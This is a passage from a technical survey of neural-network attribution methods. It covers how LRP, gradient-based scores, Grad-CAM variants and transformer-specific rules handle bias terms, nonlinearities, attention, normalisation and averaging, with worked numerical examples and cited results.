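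Without the last factor, this is the ordinary backpropagation rule for gradients. In the small network, the factor is 3/4 at h1, 2 at h2 and 5/4 at the output. The path from x2 through h2 has a gradient-times-input score of −2, and multiplying it by 2 and 5/4 gives the −5 above.

The argument is correct for this version of LRP in a ReLU network. But *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes that the difference disappears when the calculation includes the bias, which makes the factor 1. The argument also doesn't cover rules such as z-plus, which differ from gradients even in a network without bias terms.

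### When a neuron's value comes mostly from its bias

The factor a_j/(a_j − b_j) becomes very large when the bias supplies nearly all of a neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 1, a bias of 1 and two inputs that contribute 0.011 and −0.010 has an activation of 1.001, so the factor is 1.001/0.001 = 1,001.

| Treatment of the bias | First input | Second input | Bias | Lost |
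|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as an input | 1.1% | −1.0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Left out | 1,100% | −1,000% | – | 0% |
| Left out, ε = 0.001 | 550% | −500% | – | 50% |
| Left out, ε = 0.1 | 10.9% | −9.9% | – | 99% |

When a neuron's activation comes mostly from its bias, the contributions from its two inputs may be tiny and nearly cancel. A method that leaves out the bias divides the whole activation between those two contributions, so it gives them huge scores of opposite sign. A small change in either contribution can then change both scores enormously.

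The epsilon rule makes the numbers look reasonable by adding ε to the denominator. In effect, it replaces each neuron's real bias with an artificial one of the same size for every neuron, then discards the artificial bias's share. In the last row, the inputs still get about ten times their correct shares, and nothing shows that the missing 99% belonged to the bias. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes this loss as relevance that the stabiliser absorbs when contributions are weak or contradictory. Ancona and colleagues note that conservation requires ε to be negligible, but a negligible ε wouldn't bring the scores in the second row under control.

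Counting the bias removes the problem. A weighted sum can still be close to zero, which makes the individual shares large, but under LRP-0 the neuron's relevance is then small in the same proportion. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the value of ε somewhat arbitrary and points out that computing the scores as gradient times input avoids the division, so no stabiliser is necessary. Some users choose a large ε on purpose. For example, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses 0.1 to get smoother scores.

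### Scoring each bias as an input

The simplest remedy, which follows the proof of the identity, is to add a separate input fixed at 1 for each bias term, run the backward pass, and report the scores of these inputs next to those of the pixels. Each score then belongs to a known neuron, whereas a single input shared by all the biases would give only the total, which is −2 on the image (1, 2).

The method also works for neurons inside the network. *AdjointBackMapV2* (2021) adds the bias terms of all layers to the input in this way and reconstructs the value of any unit in a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the reconstruction error was close to zero.

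Displaying the scores is harder, because bias terms don't correspond to individual pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret's heatmap, FullGrad, takes the absolute bias scores in each convolutional channel, rescales them, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. It did better than integrated gradients and Grad-CAM in two pixel-removal tests. However, rescaling breaks the identity, and the map omits the bias terms of fully connected layers. Grabska-Barwińska got better maps by replacing the bias scores with hidden-layer activations multiplied by their gradients, so FullGrad's success may come from combining several layers rather than from including bias terms.

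### Subtracting a baseline

Baseline methods need no separate bias scores because subtracting the baseline's output cancels the constants. With a black baseline, x1 gets a score of 4 and x2 gets a score of 1.

The bias terms still affect these scores by determining when each ReLU switches on. Changing the bias inside h1 from −1 to −2 lowers the logit to 3. The black image still has a logit of 0, so integrated gradients now gives the pixels 3 and 0. Gradient times input still gives them 5 and 2, and the score of the bias inside h1 accounts for the whole change, going from −2 to −4. Using a baseline therefore attributes part of the bias terms' effect to the pixels.

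### Spreading the bias over the inputs

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, propose bias backpropagation, which gives every pixel a share of the bias. The method starts at the output layer, divides that layer's bias among its inputs, adds each share to the receiving neuron's existing bias score, and repeats this down to the pixels. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting maps complement gradient maps.

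The difficulty is choosing how to divide each bias. In the small network, an equal split gives each hidden neuron 0.5 from the output bias of 1. Adding this to the neurons' own bias scores of −2 and −1 gives −1.5 and −0.5. Dividing each of these equally between the pixels gives each pixel a total of −1, so the final scores are 5 − 1 = 4 and 2 − 1 = 1.

Splitting each bias in proportion to the signed contributions instead gives 6.25 and −1.25, the same scores as leaving the bias out of the shares.

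| Treatment | x1 | x2 | Bias terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each bias as an input | 5 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| Subtract a black baseline | 4 | 1 | – | 5 |
| Spread each bias equally | 4 | 1 | – | 5 |
| Spread each bias by signed contribution | 6.25 | −1.25 | – | 5 |

The second and third rows match by coincidence. On (4, 2), the baseline gives x1 a score of 16.4 and the equal split gives it 15.5.

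Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with one score per pixel can't, in general, both account for the logit and depend only on the linear formula that applies around the image. The formula for D pixels has D weights and a constant, and D scores can't preserve all D + 1 numbers. No rule for spreading the bias over the pixels can therefore be entirely satisfactory. Separate bias scores avoid the conflict by adding more numbers.

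### Training without bias terms

Another option is to build a classifier without bias terms. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without them. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Difference between attribution methods with biases | Without biases |
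|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. The two methods agree in bias-free networks because multiplying the input by a positive number leaves the gradients unchanged. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line from zero to the image, so averaging it along the line gives the gradient at the image. The small remaining differences come from approximating the integral.

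A single gradient can then replace the 128 that Hesse and colleagues used for integrated gradients. In one of their tests, they blurred the least important pixels first and measured how high the correct class's logit stayed. On the bias-free AlexNet, both methods scored 7.38, compared with 3.87 for the plain gradient and 3.81 for random scores. Integrated gradients scored 7.57 on the ordinary AlexNet, so removing the biases reduced the computation needed for good attributions but showed no sign of improving them.

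Removing the biases and retraining has other drawbacks. A bias-free network gives every class a logit of zero on an all-zero image, which the method implicitly uses as its baseline. Retraining also produces a different network, so the new network's scores don't explain the original one. The new network does handle changes in contrast well, because multiplying an image by 0.3 multiplies every logit by 0.3 and leaves their order unchanged.

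Trained networks can sometimes adapt to having no bias terms. Grabska-Barwińska fine-tuned networks to match their original outputs while gradually reducing their bias terms to zero. VGG-16 fully recovered its accuracy, and ResNet-50 recovered over 99% of it. In every layer of the new ResNet-50, the neurons' scores added up to the gazelle logit, now 20.2, which makes scores from different layers easier to compare. Signed pixel maps became more accurate, but the best unsigned maps didn't improve. She concluded that completeness isn't essential for interpretability.

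### Is a bias score an explanation?

A bias has the same value on every image, but its effect on the output can differ because the ReLUs determine, for each image, whether it reaches the output. A bias can therefore help explain why the network classified one image differently from another.

| Image | Bias inside h1 | Bias inside h2 | Output bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
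| (4, 2) | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A bias score therefore partly records which neurons are active, and this pattern can contain a lot of information about the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which the bias part of the logits alone classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Constant logits would give every image the same class and reach only 1%, so the rest of that accuracy must come from the pattern of active neurons.

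The saturated function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows that bias scores can leave the cause of a change in output unexplained. At x = 2, the full-gradient scores are 0 for x, 0 for the inner bias and 1 for the outer bias. At x = 0, they are 0, −1 and 1. Raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, but only the inner bias's score changed. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer these scores to baseline methods because they don't require choosing a baseline. The scores describe the arithmetic correctly, but they don't show what switched the inner ReLU off.

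A network with a large bias share may still work without its bias terms. When Grabska-Barwińska set the bias terms of more than 20 ImageNet classifiers to zero without retraining, VGG-16 lost no more than 1% of its accuracy, even though LRP-0 gives it a bias share of 92%. Most of the others failed completely, and all of the failed networks used batch normalisation.

In the small network, by contrast, the bias terms decide the classification in favour of the first class, even though they lower its logit by 2. The second class, with logit y′ = 2·h1 − 3, has a pixel total of 8 and a bias total of −5. The first class therefore has the higher logit, 5 to 3, but without the bias terms the second would be higher, 8 to 7. We can see this effect only by comparing the bias scores for both logits.

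## How nonlinearity breaks additive scores

On the image (1, 2), deleting the weight from x1 to h1 lowers the logit by 4, and so does deleting the weight from x2 to h1. Deleting both lowers it by only 6. Each weight adds 2 to the sum inside h1 and the bias adds −1, so deleting both weights leaves a sum of −1, which the ReLU raises to 0.

The missing 2 is an interaction, an effect that belongs to the pair of weights. Two scores can't describe it, because they would have to be 4 and 4 to predict the single deletions but add up to 6 to predict the joint one. A method that gives each part one number must therefore divide the interaction by some convention or leave it out. On the image (4, 2), the single deletions lower the logit by 16 and 4 and the joint deletion lowers it by 18, and three conventions give three different answers:

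| Method | x1 to h1 | x2 to h1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × gradient | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Shapley values | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Gradient averaged while both weights grow from zero | 14.4 | 3.6 | 18 |

Weight times gradient matches the single deletions and assigns the missing 2 to the bias inside h1. Shapley values subtract half of the interaction from each weight's score, while the averaged gradient subtracts it in proportion to the weights' contributions. No measurement on the network could determine which division is right. The problem also grows quickly with size, since a layer of ten neurons has ten scores but 1,023 possible groups of neurons to remove.

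### Scores that jump

The logit of a ReLU network never jumps when the image changes slightly, but its gradient can jump. In the small network, with x2 held at 2, h2 switches on when x1 falls below 3. The table gives the LRP-0 scores, which equal gradient times input, on either side of that point.

| Image | h2 | Logit | x1 | x2 | Bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.01, 2) | 0 | 15.04 | 12.04 | 4 | −1 |
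| (2.99, 2) | 0.01 | 14.95 | 14.95 | 2 | −2 |

The score of x2 halves while the logit changes by less than 1%. The contributions of −2.99, 2 and 1 inside h2 almost cancel. LRP-0 leaves them out of the scores while h2 is off and includes them in full as soon as h2 is on. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the size of such a jump depends on the contributions that cancel inside the neuron, however small the change in the image. The scores of h1 and h2 barely change, but the score of the weight from x1 to h2 goes from 0 to 2.99.

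The z-plus rule has no jumps at a ReLU, because a neuron that is about to switch off has almost no relevance to pass on, and positive shares can't magnify it. Alpha-beta is usually continuous there too, except when a neuron supplies the first positive or negative contribution to a neuron above it, as h2 does here. At (3.01, 2), the logit has no negative contributions, so the corrected alpha-beta rule gives h1 about 14 and the output bias 1. At (2.99, 2), the usual setting of alpha = 2 and beta = 1 gives h1 about 28, the output bias 2 and h2 about −15. The relevance of h2 is then as large in magnitude as the logit, although its activation is only 0.01.

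Max-pooling causes a jump in scores that is harder to avoid, because every LRP rule in Gibaru and Nyiri's comparison assigns all of a block's relevance to its largest activation. If two activations are 0.900 and 0.899, raising the second to 0.901 moves the entire score from the first neuron to the second. Integrated gradients also jumps if both activations rise in proportion from zero, because the same activation is largest along the whole path. Shapley values would give each neuron about 0.45 both before and after the change.

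To see how much this matters in practice, Gibaru and Nyiri added random noise to 40 photographs. The noise had a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵, hundreds of times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. In VGG-16, it changed the logit by a median of 5 · 10⁻⁶, switched 176 of the 13.6 million ReLUs on or off, and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling blocks.

| Rule | Median change in pixel map |
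|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5% |
| z-plus | 0.06% |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1), corrected | 0.073% |
| Activity-weighted | 0.11% |

The difference between LRP-0 and the other rules fits the theory about ReLUs. Under the other rules, the thousands of changed winners seem to have degraded the pixel maps only a little, probably because the competing activations are neighbours in one channel and depend on mostly the same pixels. The hidden neurons' scores can still swap completely, but the experiment measured only pixel maps, so the effect on individual neurons is unknown.

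### GELU, layer normalisation and residual sums

ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network whose hidden activations can be negative, differs from VGG-16 in three ways that matter for attribution.

- Its nonlinearity is GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For negative z, the output is slightly negative.
- Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the activations at each position and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike trained batch normalisation, it computes both numbers afresh for every image.
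- Each block adds its output to its input, in what is called a residual sum.

On 200 photographs, Gibaru and Nyiri found that z-plus lost a median of 45% of the logit. The losses occurred at residual sums in which both contributions were negative, because the rule divides relevance only among positive contributions. Their repair divides the relevance at these sums among the negative contributions instead, so contributions of −3 and −1 get 75% and 25%. With this change, the scores conserve the logit again.

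LRP-0's pixel scores summed to the logit, but their rank correlation with gradient times input was only 0.12. One cause is GELU, where LRP-0 multiplies by the ratio of output to input, Φ(z), while backpropagation multiplies by the slope. At z = −1, the ratio is 0.16 and the slope is −0.08, so the two methods can give a contribution opposite signs. The other cause is layer normalisation. Gibaru and Nyiri held its standard deviation constant for LRP, whereas the true gradient accounts for how it changes with the image.

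LRP-0 was the more faithful of the two in the patch-blurring test described earlier, scoring 0.216 against 0.063. The repaired z-plus rule also scored 0.216, so it had no advantage over LRP-0 here, although it had a large one on VGG-16. The activity-weighted rule did best, at 0.249. When the researchers kept only its top 10% of pixels and blurred the rest, 47% of the correctly classified photographs kept their class, compared with 41% for repaired z-plus. Dividing by a layer's largest activation makes less sense when activations can be negative, and rescaling each layer from its smallest to its largest value instead raised the 47% to 53%.

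The corrected alpha-beta rule's scores also added up to the logit, but their absolute values added up to a median of 21 times the logit. All these measurements concern pixels, but the loss at residual sums happens inside the network, so it also affects unrepaired z-plus scores for hidden neurons below those sums.

### Attention multiplies activations

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector of activations, called a token. For each token, an attention layer compares the token's query vector with the key vectors of all tokens. Softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to one. The layer's output for that token is the sum of all tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. The attention weights are also activations computed from the image, so the layer multiplies activations by activations.

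If the output is a · v, gradient times input counts the product twice. The gradient for a is v and the gradient for v is a, so each factor gets the whole product and the total is 2 · a · v. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that the same double counting occurs for any product of two functions that each satisfy the full-gradient identity.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with softmax and centred inputs, the total attribution is off by an amount that depends on the covariance between the match scores and the token vectors. This covariance is unlikely to be zero because the network computes the match scores from the tokens.

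Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. The layer then becomes a weighted sum of the values, so the usual LRP rules apply. Later papers call this method CP-LRP. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead splits each product's relevance equally between the attention weight and the value. It then passes the attention weight's share back through a linear approximation of softmax to the queries and keys.

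Suppose a token can attend to two others, whose values are 10 and 0 and whose match scores are 2.2 and 0. The attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 9.

| Method | Value of 10 | Match score of 2.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 9 | 1.98 | 10.98 |
| AttnLRP | 4.5 | 0.99 | 5.49 |
| CP-LRP | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Fall in output when set to zero | 9 | 4 | – |

Only CP-LRP conserves the output, but it gives the match score no credit, even though setting that score to zero would lower the output from 9 to 5. This defect is worse for hidden units than for pixels, because a pixel can still get credit through the values, while a neuron that only helps form queries or keys always scores zero. AttnLRP gives such neurons credit, but most of the relevance that reaches the attention weight disappears in the softmax step.

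### Equal splits depend on the grouping

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows another weakness in AttnLRP's equal split: the scores depend on the order of multiplication. Take the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets a score of 12 and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. Yet setting any one factor to zero lowers the product by 24 in either order.

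They confirmed the problem on MNIST with two attention networks that had no softmax. The networks shared the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Their AttnLRP pixel scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but almost none with the effect of removing single pixels (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, as it must for networks that compute the same function, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the removal effects, so giving equal functions equal scores doesn't ensure that the scores match the effects of removing pixels.

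They also compared the methods on BERT, a language transformer with ordinary softmax attention. On short film reviews, the correlation between a word's score and the effect of removing that word was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. Most of CP-LRP's advantage came from treating attention weights as constants in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. In tests that removed words cumulatively, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones. CP-LRP therefore has a clear advantage only when single words are removed from short reviews, and this advantage may not extend to images.

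### Normalisation can erase the scores

Layer normalisation causes a more drastic failure. Doubling every activation that enters the layer also doubles their standard deviation, so the output stays almost the same. The scaling argument from the full-gradient identity then implies that the gradient-times-activation scores at the layer's input add up to about zero. Ali and colleagues calculate that the fraction of relevance that survives the layer is ε/(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance survives.

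For example, normalising the activations 3 and 1 gives 1 and −1. Both gradients of the first output are zero, because small changes to either activation leave the outputs at 1 and −1. Holding the standard deviation constant at 1 makes the first output half the difference between the activations, so they score 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1. Ali and colleagues use this repair along with the one for attention. In a standard vision transformer, nothing bypasses the last normalisation layer, so without this repair, even the scores of the hidden activations just below that layer add up to nearly zero.

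*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early LRP methods for transformers did not handle GELU. LibraGrad handles it by treating Φ(z) as a constant, which gives the same factor that LRP-0 used on ConvNeXt-Tiny. It also holds attention weights and standard deviations constant, and it halves the gradient of each branch where a network multiplies two ordinary branches together. These changes restore the full-gradient identity without altering the forward pass.

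Mehri and colleagues tested the correction on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, by hiding parts of each image, starting with the highest-scoring. The figures are averages over four image collections, and a higher figure means that hiding those parts reduced accuracy more.

| Method | Ordinary gradients | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| XGradCAM+ | 41.9 | 59.4 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

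Random scores reached 26.9, compared with 33.9 for Ali and colleagues' method and 40.6 for AttnLRP. Restoring the identity barely helped input times gradient, and on a set of medical X-rays it worsened the result from 25.5 to 21.6. Methods that use hidden layers gained much more, such as FullGrad+, which adds up activation times gradient and the bias scores from every layer. This suggests that the corrected gradients are more useful at hidden layers than at the pixels, but Mehri and colleagues combined them into image maps and did not test the scores of separate neurons.

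### Newer transformers

Some recent vision transformers restrict attention to parts of the image, merge neighbouring patches or replace softmax. *HiLRP* sorts their operations into four kinds (weighted sums, products of activations, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements) and gives each kind one rule. For attention it uses CP-LRP, which retained 82% of the relevance in the paper's tests, compared with 29% for AttnLRP's softmax rule. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) also found that CP-LRP conserved relevance substantially better on the DINOv3 transformer.

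The next table compares *HiLRP* with AttnLRP on five such networks. AttnLRP used ordinary gradients wherever it had no rule. "Total" is the sum of the pixel scores divided by the logit, so 1 is perfect. "Hits" is the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel was on the labelled object.

| Network | AttnLRP total | AttnLRP hits | *HiLRP* total | *HiLRP* hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
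| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

AttnLRP's scores add up to zero or to three times the logit, but they usually point to the object, so a user who checked only the heatmap would not notice the error. *HiLRP*'s scores don't collapse to zero, but at the pixels they add up to as little as 13% of the logit. According to the paper, the rule used in the first layers causes this shortfall. The paper's claim of near-exact conservation applies to the tokens inside the network. On EfficientViT-B2, conservation also depends on that rule's setting, which the theory doesn't determine.

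Some of these failures are software errors. If a program misses one variant of a normalisation layer, that layer can wipe out the relevance without warning, so *HiLRP* stops whenever a normalisation layer runs without its rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP rules to the individual operations that automatic differentiation records, so users don't have to write rules for each new architecture.

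In *HiLRP*'s tests, AttnLRP's softmax rule located objects better than CP-LRP on ViT-B, although its conservation error was more than twice as large. These comparisons again concern pixels, so the pruning tests by Hatefi and colleagues are better evidence for internal units. CP-LRP gives a score of zero to every neuron that forms queries and keys, so a test of these neurons would need to remove them one at a time and compare the fall in the logit with AttnLRP's scores.

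## What averaging hides

A convolutional channel has a score at every image position, a filter has a score for each of its weights, and all these scores change from image to image. Most rankings average them to get one number per channel, filter or neuron. Even if every score is correct, the average can be zero for a part that matters a lot.

### Averaging over positions

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight a channel by the average gradient of the logit over its positions:

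α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

Here A_k(i,j) is the activation of channel k at position (i,j), and Z is the number of positions. The heatmap is the sum of all channels' activations, each multiplied by its channel's α, with negative totals set to zero.

The average loses information whenever the gradient differs between positions. Suppose a channel responds to blue and has only two positions, the bottom and top of the image. Blue at the bottom is probably water, so it raises the logit for "boat" by 3 per unit of activation, while blue at the top lowers it by 3. The average gradient is zero, so the channel gets no weight. The table shows this case and two others, with the bottom position first.

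| Case | Gradients | Activations | α | Activation × α | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite effects | 3, −3 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 6, −3 |
| Unequal effects | 3, −1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 6, −1 |
| Top ignored | 2, 0 | 1, 5 | 1 | 1, 5 | 2, 0 |

When blue has unequal effects on the logit across the image, Grad-CAM gives the top of the image a positive score even though blue there lowers the logit. When the network ignores the top, Grad-CAM still gives it the highest score.

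In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) propose HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as in the last column. They prove that if a network ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM's score for each position in the last convolutional layer is that position's exact contribution to the logit. On their chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

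The average of activation times gradient over positions equals the average activation times the average gradient, plus the covariance of the two. Grad-CAM's averaging loses exactly this covariance. In the example with opposite effects, the covariance is 1.5 per position, which accounts for the channel's entire contribution of 3.

A variant called XGradCAM gives more weight to gradients at positions where the channel is more active. When the two positions have opposite effects, the channel's weight becomes (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·(−3) = 1, and the scores are 2 and 1. Their total of 3 is correct, but the top gets 1 instead of −3. If activations can't be negative, a method with one weight per channel can't give opposite signs to two positions in the same channel.

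### A network that can't see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested these methods on a relative of VGG16 in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024). They fixed at zero all weights from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last convolutional layer, which made the lowest 24% of the image invisible to the classifier. The classifier still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the restriction. They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. The table gives the size of the map in the invisible part as a percentage of the whole map's size, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

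| Method | Weight of a channel | Composite photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | Average weighted by activation | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in logit when the channel is removed | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0% | 0% |

Ablation-CAM scores each channel by the effect of removing it, which is a sound measure. Its error comes from spreading that score over positions in proportion to activation. Someone who only wants to rank channels can use the removal effect and skip the spreading.

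HiResCAM scores zero by construction, because the gradients from the blocked rows are zero. But its maps leave 61% of the image blank. Only 24% is invisible to the model, because neurons in the unblocked rows also respond to pixels further down.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive even at positions the network ignores, unless the image is black there. Random weights make positive and negative totals equally likely, and Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero, so the average has to be positive. This proof is therefore weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than the trained network's behavior.

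### The case for averaging gradients

The main argument for Grad-CAM is that it exactly generalises CAM, an earlier method for networks that average each channel over positions before a single final layer. In such networks, every position of a channel has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. ResNets and DenseNets have this design, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at their last convolutional layer, as Draelos and Carin prove. To compare the methods, they had to use versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 modified to remove the pooling. Their criticism of averaging therefore matters for networks like VGG16 and for earlier layers of ResNets. VGG16 has three fully connected layers, however, so their guarantee for HiResCAM doesn't hold there either.

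Selvaraju and colleagues also compared maps with the effect of covering patches of the image. On 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even the highest correlation is weak, and the experiment predates HiResCAM by four years. In a test of locating objects, replacing the average gradient with the maximum barely changed the error, from 59.65% to 59.96%. Taking absolute values of the gradients lowered it to 58.19%, though the maps looked somewhat worse.

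Grad-CAM also outlines objects better. In Draelos and Carin's experiments, its maps overlapped the labelled objects by 31.8% on the modified ResNet, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM, and by 29.4% on the modified DenseNet, compared with 28.9%. Draelos and Carin rightly reply that overlap doesn't measure correctness, since a network may recognise a boat by the water. But their own measure of correctness is circular, because it is a map's distance from the contributions at each position, which are the HiResCAM scores by definition.

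The two maps can also be very similar in practice, as *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found for two malware files converted to images. The paper predicts larger differences at intermediate layers. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice as one between HiResCAM's faithfulness and Grad-CAM's smoothness.

Cancellation can also occur when a method adds up channels at one position. For networks that predict angles, *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) makes separate maps from the positive and negative gradients and then combines them. The combined map beat a standard map when the task was to predict the time of day from photographs of plants, but the paper found no difference when the task was to predict an object's orientation. The combined and standard maps also explained different outputs, so the gain may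 not come from separating the signs.

### Averaging over the weights of a filter

Some filter scores, including the standardised scores described earlier, start from an average over the filter's weights. Suppose filters A and B have nine weights each. In A, deleting one particular weight changes the logit by 9, and deleting any other changes nothing. In B, deleting any one weight changes the logit by 2. The average is 1 for A and 2 for B, although A contains the most influential weight. Adding 27 weights of zero to A would cut its average to 0.25 without changing what it computes.

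Adding up absolute scores avoids this problem but favours large filters. With 64 input channels, a 3 × 3 filter has 576 weights and a 1 × 1 filter has 64. If noise adds 0.1 to each weight's absolute score, it adds 57.6 to the larger filter's total and 6.4 to the smaller one's.

A signed sum is easier to justify for scoring a whole filter, because the weight-times-gradient products for a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias add up to the neuron's activation times its gradient. The largest absolute product is more useful for finding a single decisive weight.

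Chen and colleagues found a narrow band of decisive parameters around the top 0.1% by size, or about one weight for every two filters of 576 weights each. If those parameters are batch-normalisation scale factors, as suggested earlier, averaging a filter's weights leaves them out completely. Chen and colleagues also report that about a third of the largest 10% of weights had minimal impact, so the large average effect for that group doesn't describe all its members.

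### The vanishing mean gradient

A neuron that adds 3 to a logit on half the images and subtracts 3 on the rest has an average contribution of zero. Training causes this kind of cancellation in gradients of the loss, because every weight's average gradient is zero at a minimum.

Suppose the losses on two images are (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². Their average is lowest at w = 2, where the gradients are 2 and −2. The average gradient is zero, but deleting the weight raises the average loss from 1 to 5.

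*Stability Based Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep CNNs* (2018) likewise notes that the loss on single images can depend on a weight whose average gradient is near zero. It also warns that the average may not be zero when pruning starts. Weight decay is one reason. If a penalty of λw² is added for each weight, training settles where the average gradient of the loss is −2λw. Multiplying this gradient by the weight gives −2λw², so at such a minimum, ranking weights by the absolute value of the product gives the same order as magnitude pruning.

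The Taylor score of Molchanov and colleagues avoids the cancellation because it averages absolute values. If a channel's scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ·√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the Taylor score measures how much the estimated effect varies between images. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) says that a first-order score seems an odd choice after training, but reports that pruning with it cut the computation of a gesture-recognition network from over 37 billion operations to 3 billion, with a 2.6% loss of accuracy.

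Taking absolute values before averaging doesn't help when the weight already minimizes the loss on every image. If both losses were (w − 2)², both gradients would be zero at w = 2, and so would their average absolute value. Yet deleting the weight would raise the loss from 0 to 4. The *Optimal Brain Damage* score, which uses second derivatives, gives the correct rise of 4 in both examples.

### Mean of shares or share of totals

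The average share of a logit also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. On the image (2, 1), the small network has h1 = 4, h2 = 0 and a logit of 9, of which h1 contributes 8. We can summarize this image and the image (1, 2) together in two ways.

| Part | Share on (1, 2) | Share on (2, 1) | Mean of shares | Share of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 120% | 89% | 104% | 100% |
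| h2 | −40% | 0% | −20% | −14% |
| Bias term | 20% | 11% | 16% | 14% |

The share of totals for h1 is (6 + 8)/(5 + 9) = 100%. The mean of shares gives each image equal weight, while the share of totals gives more weight to images with large logits.

The gap can become very large if one logit is close to zero, as on the earlier image (0, 0.1), where h2 contributes −1.1 but has a share of 1,100%. Adding this image raises the mean of h2's shares from −20% to 353%, while its share of the totals only changes from −14% to −22%. Judged by the mean of shares, h2 now appears to strongly support the class, although it doesn't raise the logit on any of the three images. The share of totals is therefore usually safer, though it too becomes unstable if the logits add up to nearly zero.

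### Alternatives to the plain mean

Suppose half the images in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, and four neurons affect a logit as follows:

- A adds 1 on every image.
- B adds 3 on cats and subtracts 3 on dogs.
- C adds 20 on 4% of the cats and nothing on other images.
- D has no effect, but random errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect its measured scores.

| Neuron | Mean | Mean absolute value | Means on cats and dogs | 10th and 90th percentiles |
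|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3, −3 | −3, 3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0 | 1.6 | 0, 0 | −2.6, 2.6 |

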